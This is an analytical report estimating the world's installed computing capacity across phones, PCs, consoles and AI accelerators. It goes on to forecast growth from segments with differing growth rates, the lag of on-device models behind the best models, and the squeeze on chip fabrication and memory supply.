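Comparisons between segments depend on how the researcher classifies GPUs and signal processors. In 2007, PCs had 66% of general-purpose capacity, which was about 2% of general-purpose and specialized capacity combined. The phones' share of the combined total was about 0.2%. Most GPUs were in PCs and consoles, so counting each chip as part of the device that contains it would give PCs and consoles a very large share of the total. It would also add signal processors to the phones' share.

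The classification is a bigger problem today because GPUs and NPUs provide most of a phone's peak arithmetic performance, and Nvidia's accelerators originated as GPUs. Continuing the 2007 categories unchanged would leave nearly all of an AI data centre's computing capacity out of the general-purpose series.

### Arm chips and graphics cards

A well-known source of confusion is the very large number of small chips. Around 2021 a commenter on an online forum compared graphics cards with chips that use the Arm architecture. The commenter assumed that Nvidia and AMD sold 12 million cards a year, each capable of 20 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and that five years of sales were still in use:

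12 million × 20 trillion × 5 = 1.2 × 10^21 operations per second.

About 27 billion Arm chips were sold in 2020. At 10 billion operations per second each, again over five years, they give

27 billion × 10 billion × 5 = 1.35 × 10^21 operations per second.

The commenter concluded that low-power embedded devices might have more capacity than GPUs.

Most Arm chips are microcontrollers, which do far less than 10 billion operations per second, but the calculation depends only on the average. If the 1.3 billion or so phones sold that year had provided all the capacity, each would have needed about 200 billion operations per second, which many phones can do with their GPUs. If the other 25.7 billion chips averaged 0.1 billion operations per second, they would have added only 1% to the total. The estimate is therefore plausible for phones but not for embedded devices in general.

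The figure for graphics cards is probably too low. AI Impacts' best guess for early 2023 is more than three times as high, although it counts 32-bit operations, which most GPUs perform more slowly than 16-bit ones. The AI Impacts figure probably includes the GPUs built into phones and laptops, which the forum estimate omitted. Some of the GPU capacity in one estimate is therefore Arm capacity in the other, so the two estimates can't simply be added or compared.

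A second objection is that nobody could use billions of small chips together. The devices have limited batteries and slow connections, and their owners control them. Naik adds that application-specific chips generally can't switch to new tasks. In 2014 the largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, reached 18 × 10^15 operations per second, less than 0.3% of what the world's general-purpose computers could do even in 2007. The objection doesn't affect estimates of installed capacity, but it is decisive for estimates of how much computing could go into one large job, such as training an AI model.

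### The stock of AI accelerators

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is the best current inventory of a single segment, AI accelerators, and covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It counts them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPU v7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

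Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing capacity above 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates the figure to 8 January 2026 and reports that these chips need more than 10 gigawatts of power. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so together the chips could perform about 3 × 10^22 operations per second.

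In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% range 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. Epoch fitted the trend to the capacity sold each quarter, not to the total stock, but the two grow at the same rate if growth is steady.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on 29 October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The earlier trend line combined the surge with the slower years, so the 2.5-fold rate is the better guide to recent sales. Total installed capacity responds to changes in sales with a delay. It tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

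Installed computing capacity grows through both more chips and faster chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total capacity it shipped doubled, so each chip was about 21% faster on average. Most adults already own a phone, so nearly all the growth in phone capacity has to come from faster chips.

Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips have 90% ranges that span a factor of about two. The Amazon figures are the least certain. Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered, though some wait months before a data centre switches them on, and it doesn't subtract retired chips. At recent growth rates, neither choice changes the total much. The inventory contains no phones, PCs or gaming cards, which is a larger limitation for comparing segments.

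### A rough inventory for December 2026

No careful recent inventory seems to cover phones, PCs and data centres together. The closest substitute is a guess by the economist Brad DeLong, whose *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs* (2026) puts the world's capacity at about 10^10 TOPS, with only 4 × 10^8 in data centres and other intensively used systems. The data-centre figure is far too low, since Epoch AI's figure for the stock in January 2026 is about 3 × 10^10 TOPS. DeLong also gives the Hilbert and López figure for 2006 as 10^5 TOPS, about a fortieth of what their estimates imply.

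The table below is a new rough estimate in 8-bit operations, to match Epoch AI's unit. The accelerator figure is the January stock of 15 million H100-equivalents, projected forward at 2.5-fold growth a year. The other rows are based on round-number assumptions. For phones, these are that a fifth have a modern NPU and average 17 TOPS, and the rest average 2 TOPS.

| Device | Units in use | Peak TOPS per unit | Installed capacity (operations per second) | Share |
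|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 5 billion | 5 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 22% |
| PCs with built-in graphics only | 1.3 billion | 4 | 0.5 × 10^22 | 5% |
| PCs with a separate GPU | 0.2 billion | 50 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 9% |
| Game consoles | 0.2 billion | 15 | 0.3 × 10^22 | 3% |
| Server CPUs | 0.1 billion | 10 | 0.1 × 10^22 | 1% |
| AI accelerators | 35 million H100-equivalents | 2,000 | 7.0 × 10^22 | 61% |
| Total | | | 11.4 × 10^22 | |

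On these assumptions, phones, PCs and consoles together can perform about 4.3 × 10^22 operations per second, and AI accelerators overtook them around May 2026. This date is very uncertain, since an error of a factor of two in the total for personal devices would move it about nine months earlier or later. DeLong's claim that most of the world's computing capacity is in pockets and on desks may therefore have been true as recently as a year ago.

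The phone row is the least reliable. The average phone would need about 14 TOPS for phones to match the accelerators in total capacity. Apple's best recent phones exceed that, but most phones in use are older or much cheaper, and the true average could easily be 2 or 10 TOPS.

Counting 8-bit operations favours AI accelerators, whose designers devote most of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. An H100 performs about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, a thirtieth of its 8-bit rate. 35 million H100-equivalents would therefore perform 2.3 × 10^21 32-bit operations per second, and the real figure is probably lower, since newer chips have gained speed mostly at low precision. AI Impacts' best guess for all GPUs and TPUs was already 4.0 × 10^21 in early 2023, when AI accelerators were a small part of the total. Consumer devices therefore probably still lead in 32-bit arithmetic, though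 this is somewhat uncertain because AI Impacts' low estimate was 1.4 × 10^21.

Accounting for usage removes most of that doubt about effective capacity. If accelerators run at 50% of their peak on average, server CPUs at 30% and personal devices at 5%, accelerators do about 93% of the world's 8-bit operations and phones about 3%. The 5% is a high estimate for personal devices, since DeLong's guesses imply about 1%. Even if phones, PCs and consoles ran at 10%, accelerators would do nearly 90%.

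## Forecasting total capacity when segments grow at different rates

In the rough inventory for December 2026, phones hold 22% of the world's installed capacity and AI accelerators hold 61%. Accelerator capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year, and phone capacity by perhaps 15%. A forecast of the total for 2031 could apply one growth rate to the whole inventory, or it could project each segment separately and add the results. If each segment keeps growing at its own steady rate, the first method gives a total that is too low.

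### Adding up the segments

Let segment *i* have capacity *C*ᵢ today and grow at the continuous rate *r*ᵢ, which is the natural logarithm of its yearly growth factor. Growth of 15% a year is a continuous rate of 0.14, and 3.3-fold growth is a rate of 1.19. After *t* years, total capacity is a sum of exponentials:

*C*(*t*) = sum over all segments of *C*ᵢ × e^(*r*ᵢ*t*).

Each segment adds capacity at *r*ᵢ times its current size. Adding these amounts and dividing by the total gives the growth rate of the total:

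*R* = sum of *w*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the segment's current share. The total therefore grows at the share-weighted mean of the segments' rates.

The shares change over time, because a segment that grows faster than the total gains share, at a rate of *w*ᵢ × (*r*ᵢ − *R*). Putting this into the formula for *R* shows how fast the total's growth rate itself rises:

yearly change in *R* = sum of *w*ᵢ × (*r*ᵢ − *R*)².

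The right-hand side is the share-weighted variance of the growth rates. It is zero if all segments grow at the same rate and positive otherwise, so when the rates differ, the total's growth rate rises even though no segment's does.

In a hypothetical example, phones start with 70% of total capacity and grow 15% a year, while accelerators start with 30% and grow 3.3-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the trend from 2022 to January 2026. In the first year, total capacity grows by a factor of 0.7 × 1.15 + 0.3 × 3.3 = 1.795.

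| Year | Phones | Accelerators | Total | Growth factor over the year | Total if 1.795 continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 100 | | 100 |
| 1 | 81 | 99 | 180 | 1.80 | 180 |
| 2 | 93 | 327 | 419 | 2.34 | 322 |
| 3 | 106 | 1,078 | 1,185 | 2.83 | 578 |
| 4 | 122 | 3,558 | 3,680 | 3.11 | 1,038 |
| 5 | 141 | 11,741 | 11,881 | 3.23 | 1,863 |

After five years the total is about 119 times its starting level, whereas extending the first year's growth rate gives about 19 times. A rate fitted to past totals also underestimates the total, because it averages in years when the slow segment had a larger share.

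Over five years or more, a forecast of total capacity depends almost entirely on the growth rate of the fastest segment. In the example, if accelerators grew 2.5-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, the five-year total would be 31 times the starting level instead of 119 times. If phones did not improve at all, the total would be only 0.6% lower, so a careful estimate of phone progress adds little to the forecast.

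The error is smaller with the shares in the December 2026 inventory because accelerators already make up most of the total. If they grow 2.5-fold a year and everything else grows by 15%, the total grows 1.98-fold in the first year and 61-fold in five years. Extending the first year's rate over five years gives 30-fold growth, about half as much. The two methods nearly agree for effective capacity because accelerators provide about 93% of it.

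The total's growth can still slow if the segments' own growth rates fall. When those rates change, the yearly change in *R* is the variance plus the share-weighted mean of the rate changes. At the December 2026 shares, the total's growth would start to slow if accelerator growth fell from 2.5-fold to below about 2-fold within a year.

Hilbert and López's estimates for 1986 to 2007 fit the formula. The capacity of general-purpose computers grew by 61% a year and that of application-specific ones by 86%, while the general-purpose share of the total fell from 41% to 3%. The formula gives total growth of 76% a year at the start and 85% at the end, and the estimated totals imply an average between these rates, 81%.

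### Units, performance per unit and retirement

A segment's rate combines several things that can change separately. From one year to the next,

installed capacity = last year's capacity + units sold × performance per new unit − capacity retired.

Most phone sales replace old phones, so phone capacity depends on how far the average phone in use trails the newest one.

Suppose owners buy the same number of phones every year, keep each for four years, and new phones improve by 14% a year, close to the recent gain in Apple's scores. If this year's phone has a speed of 100, last year's has 88, and phones from the two years before that have 77 and 67. The average is 83, about 1.4 years behind the newest phone. If owners keep their phones for five years, the average falls to 78.

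A constant lag doesn't change the growth rate, but a change in sales does, and it affects fast-growing segments much more. In the four-year phone fleet, the newest phones provide 30% of the capacity. In a four-year fleet of accelerators whose sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the newest chips provide 62%. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports a similar pattern for real chips, with Nvidia's new flagships accounting for most of the computing power of its chips in use within three years of release.

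If the capacity sold stayed flat for one year, growth would drop from 150% to 58% in the accelerator fleet, but only from 14% to 10% in the phone fleet. Phone capacity is therefore fairly easy to forecast a few years ahead. Accelerator capacity is the most important input to the total, but also the least stable because it depends heavily on next year's orders.

### A forecast that failed

In his 2014 notes, Naik guessed that the world's computers could together perform 10^22 to 10^24 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) at full capacity. He relied on Hilbert and López's growth rates for 1986 to 2007. Extending those rates to 2014, separately for general-purpose and application-specific computers, gives about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOPS, near the bottom of Naik's range.

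The top of the range probably has another source. Naik's figure for full capacity is exactly 100 times the same notes' figure for computing actually done. But the notes treated one of Hilbert and López's estimates of installed capacity as computing actually done, so scaling up for idle machines may have counted idle capacity twice. Naik called the figures a "guesstimate" and said that running every machine at full capacity would take a prohibitive amount of energy.

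AI Impacts (2016) checked the range of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOPS against the cost of hardware. The cheapest hardware it knew of, graphics cards, cost about $3 per billion FLOPS, or $1 a year over three years of use. At that price, the range would cost at least $10 trillion to $1,000 trillion a year. World output was about $80 trillion, so the cost would have been from about 13% of world output to 13 times world output.

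Grace (2016), on the AI Impacts blog, instead compared the hardware's value with the world's wealth and got a figure of 40% to 4,000%. Grace considered whether large projects might have bought hardware far more cheaply, but the Titan supercomputer was no cheaper per operation than the chips inside it. The wealth figure might also have been wrong, but comparing yearly computing costs with world output gave the same anomaly. Grace calculated that the hardware at the 2007 starting point was worth about $1 trillion, or 1.5% of world output. That is plausible, so the error lay in the years after 2007.

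AI Impacts then made its own estimate from spending. Buyers spent roughly $300 billion to $1,500 billion on hardware in 2015. At $3 per billion FLOPS, and with three years of purchases still in use, this gives 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOPS. AI Impacts lowered the bottom of the range to 7.5 × 10^19 because earlier years' purchases were probably smaller and much hardware costs more per FLOPS than the cheapest graphics card. It then raised the bottom to 2 × 10^20 because capacity was unlikely to have shrunk below Hilbert and López's 2007 estimate. Its final range for the end of 2015 was 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOPS.

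If this is right, capacity had grown by only 0% to 25% a year since 2007, compared with about 81% a year before that. Grace called the slowdown a puzzle and did not resolve it. Slower gains in performance per dollar would explain part of it, as would a fall in spending.

The cost test is a strong argument against Naik's range, because the middle and top would fail it even if the price were wrong by several-fold. AI Impacts' own range is much less certain. The spending figures differ by a factor of five, partly because sources disagree about what counts as hardware, and the bottom of the range depends on the 2007 inventory. AI Impacts now marks the page as out of date and warns that its contents may have been inaccurate even for 2015.

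The page refers readers to the later estimate of 4.0 × 10^21 for GPUs and TPUs in early 2023. The two estimates imply growth of 14% to 51% a year from the end of 2015, although the later one omits CPUs.

Extending each segment separately would not have prevented Naik's error, because the fastest segment's growth rate did not last and the forecast total is most sensitive to that rate. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* gives other examples of exponential trends that did not last. Memory makers quadrupled the capacity of a DRAM chip, the kind used for main memory, every three years for two decades, or about 59% a year. They then doubled it every two years from 1998 (41% a year), and only once between 2006 and 2010 (19% a year). Hard-drive prices fell exponentially for about 30 years until floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011. Prices rose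 for a while and then stayed comparatively flat.

A test like AI Impacts' also applies to today's forecasts. If accelerator capacity grows 2.5-fold a year for five years, a stock of 35 million H100-equivalents would grow to about 3.4 billion. The 15 million in use in January 2026 needed more than 10 gigawatts, so at that efficiency the 2031 stock would need about 2,300 gigawatts, roughly two-thirds of the world's average electricity generation. If new chips cut the whole stock's energy per operation by 30% a year, it would need about 380 gigawatts, about a tenth of today's generation. Growth of 2.5-fold a year could continue for a year or two, but a forecast that extends it to 2031 needs an explanation of where the power will come from.

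### Which capacity counts for AI

A forecast should also count only the processors that can do the work in question. Slow connections keep phones out of the training of large models, so a forecast of training capacity should include only linked accelerators and does not need to combine phone and accelerator growth rates. A single phone can run a trained model by itself to answer its owner's request, so phones count towards capacity for running models if a model good enough for the task fits on them.

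How soon that happens depends on how far small models trail the best ones. Epoch AI measured this in August 2025 for a single consumer graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. It compared the best downloadable models that fit on one card with the best models of any kind, fitted a trend line to each group, and measured the average distance between the lines:

| Measure | Average lag |
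|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combined score) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences between answers) | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI summarised the lag as 6 to 12 months. The calculation assumed 4-bit weights and a conversation of about 8,000 tokens, which limited models to 28 billion weights on the older RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the RTX 5090. Reasoning models write much longer answers, and a cache for 20,000 tokens would leave less room for weights. Developers of small models are also more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so Epoch AI thinks the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer. The lag is longest on LM Arena, the only one of the four measures based on user preferences.

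Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings on downloadable models, has no newer estimate for consumer cards. Its later findings cover downloadable models of any size, most of which need far more memory than one card has. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On tests of cyber capabilities, the lag was six to seven months in October. A model that fits on one card can't do better than the best downloadable model of any size, so its lag on the same tests must be at least as long.

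Nobody seems to have made an equally careful estimate for phones, but test scores allow a rough one. *Intelligence at pocket scale* (Artificial Analysis, August 2026) tested models that fit in 8 GB of memory, including the cache for 8,000 tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B had the best score on GPQA Diamond, 79%. In Epoch AI's data, the first model to reach 79% was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Phones therefore lag by at most about 18 months on GPQA Diamond, since Qwen3.5 9B came out before the report.

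The investor Tunguz reports that 23 months passed between OpenAI's GPT-4o and Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model that matched it on a phone. This is weaker evidence because it compares one pair of models, mainly on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Tunguz also calculates that models shrank 450-fold in that time, but this figure depends on GPT-4o's size, which OpenAI has never published.

Both figures overstate what phones can do. Artificial Analysis left out tests of long tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, because small models rarely finish them. On a test of factual knowledge, the best phone-sized model answered only 15% of questions correctly. Phones cannot yet do work of this kind, so a lag in months is not meaningful for it.

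Speed further limits the models that run on phones. On an iPhone 17 Pro, the Qwen model took more than 25 seconds to process a prompt of 1,024 tokens and generate 256, and it needed 6.9 GB of the phone's 12 GB of memory. When Artificial Analysis limited each answer to what the phone could generate in one minute, the average score of the version that reasons before answering fell from 61 to 14. The best model under this limit scored 47, and it uses only about a billion of its weights for each token.

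Most of the 5 billion phones in use are much cheaper than an iPhone 17 Pro and have less memory. A forecast of AI work could reasonably count only phones with enough memory for a useful model, and only for short requests. The share of phones that qualify could rise quickly if the average phone gained memory, but phone memory became scarce in 2026.

### Competition for fabrication and memory

The sum of exponentials treats each segment's growth rate as independent, but phone chips and accelerators come from the same factories. TSMC, which makes chips for Apple, Qualcomm, Nvidia and AMD, reports its revenue by type of customer. According to Tom's Hardware, high-performance computing accounted for 57% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and smartphones for 30%. TSMC (2026) put the shares at 66% and 22% for the second quarter of 2026. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales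 jump after profit rises 68.7%* gives 68% and 21% for the third quarter.

TSMC's total revenue rose 41% in dollars over that year, to $46.7 billion. Revenue from high-performance computing therefore grew by about 68%, while revenue from smartphones stayed at just under $10 billion. These figures are only weak evidence that accelerators are displacing phone chips. The high-performance category includes chips for PCs, and phone makers may have ordered less because they expected to sell fewer phones.

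The evidence for memory is much stronger. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, and accelerators need a stacked form of it called high-bandwidth memory. The market-research firm IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (December 2025) described the competition for wafers as "a zero-sum game", because a wafer used for an accelerator's memory is not available for a phone's. IDC expected DRAM supply to grow by only 16% in 2026. If data centres took 40 of 100 units of memory one year and bought 50% more the next, 16% growth in supply would leave 56 units for everyone else, down from 60.

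IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that memory costs had risen by about 350% in a year. Memory made up 15 to 20% of the cost of a mid-range phone's parts in 2025, so a rise of that size would add 53 to 70% to the total if the other parts' prices stayed the same. Makers shipped 255.3 million phones in the third quarter of 2026, 22% fewer than a year earlier and the largest fall IDC has recorded for any quarter. IDC also reports that many buyers were keeping their phones longer.

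IDC's forecasts show how hard the shock was to predict. The first row below gives two scenarios that IDC published while leaving its official forecast unchanged. IDC lowered its February forecast in May (IDC, 2026) and again in August (IDC, 2026). Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) reports the newest forecast, from 2 December.

| Date of forecast | Phone shipments in 2026 | Phone shipments in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
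| December 2025 (scenarios) | −2.9% or −5.2% | |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | −1.1% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | |
| December 2026 | −14% | −12.6% |

Even the pessimistic scenario of December 2025 was far too mild. In about six months, the forecast for 2027 went from a slight dip to a second large drop. IDC attributed this mainly to memory, but by May it also blamed extra costs from the war between the United States and Iran.

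Phone shipments were 1.27 billion in 2025. The newest forecast is 1.09 billion for 2026 and 953 million for 2027, which would be the first year below a billion since 2012. If new phones improve by 14% a year, the capacity that makers sell in 2027 will be about 2.5% lower than in 2025. With steady sales, it would have been 30% higher than in 2025.

The effect on the phones in use is smaller. Suppose owners bought 5 billion phones in equal numbers over the four years to 2025, sales then follow IDC's figures, and owners keep enough old phones in use to hold the total at 5 billion. The total capacity of these phones then grows by 25% in the two years to the end of 2027 instead of 30%, which leaves it only 4% below its earlier path. The lost sales continue to slow growth after that, since IDC expects shipments of just 982 million in 2028.

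A shift toward more expensive phones may offset some of the loss. Mediasat reports that shipments of phones under $200 should fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, a larger drop than in the whole market. Shipments of more expensive phones would therefore rise slightly, from about 737 million to 773 million. Cheap phones are far slower, so losing them reduces total capacity relatively little. But much of this shift probably comes from higher prices, not faster chips. A phone that cost $180 in 2025 may cost $220 in 2027 with the same chip, and the average price of all phones is expected to rise from $586 in 2026 to $682.

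Memory size matters more for AI. IDC expected the most expensive phones of 2026 to stay at 12 GB instead of moving to 16 GB, and some makers to cut specifications. The accelerator boom may therefore delay phones that could do some of the accelerators' work. PCs face the same pressure, and their shipments are forecast to fall to 227 million in 2027, the fewest since 2005.

Memory supply limits accelerators too. Mediasat reports that AI orders and multiyear contracts already take up about half of memory makers' available capacity. If supply grew by 16% a year for five years, it would reach 2.1 times today's level, and data centres would get only about four times as much memory per year as they do now, even if they took all of it. If yearly accelerator sales grew 2.5-fold each year, they would grow 98-fold over the same period, and each byte of memory would have to support more than 20 times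 as many operations per second. New factories should raise supply from 2028, and IDC expects AI customers to get their output first. But memory bandwidth already limits how fast these chips can generate text, so much of the extra computing capacity would go unused.

Because the segments compete for wafers and memory, a forecaster can link their growth rates. A scenario with fast accelerator growth through 2027 should have slower growth in phones and PCs, and one in which AI spending falls should have cheaper memory and a quicker recovery in phone sales. Combining the highest rate for every segment would count the same wafers twice.
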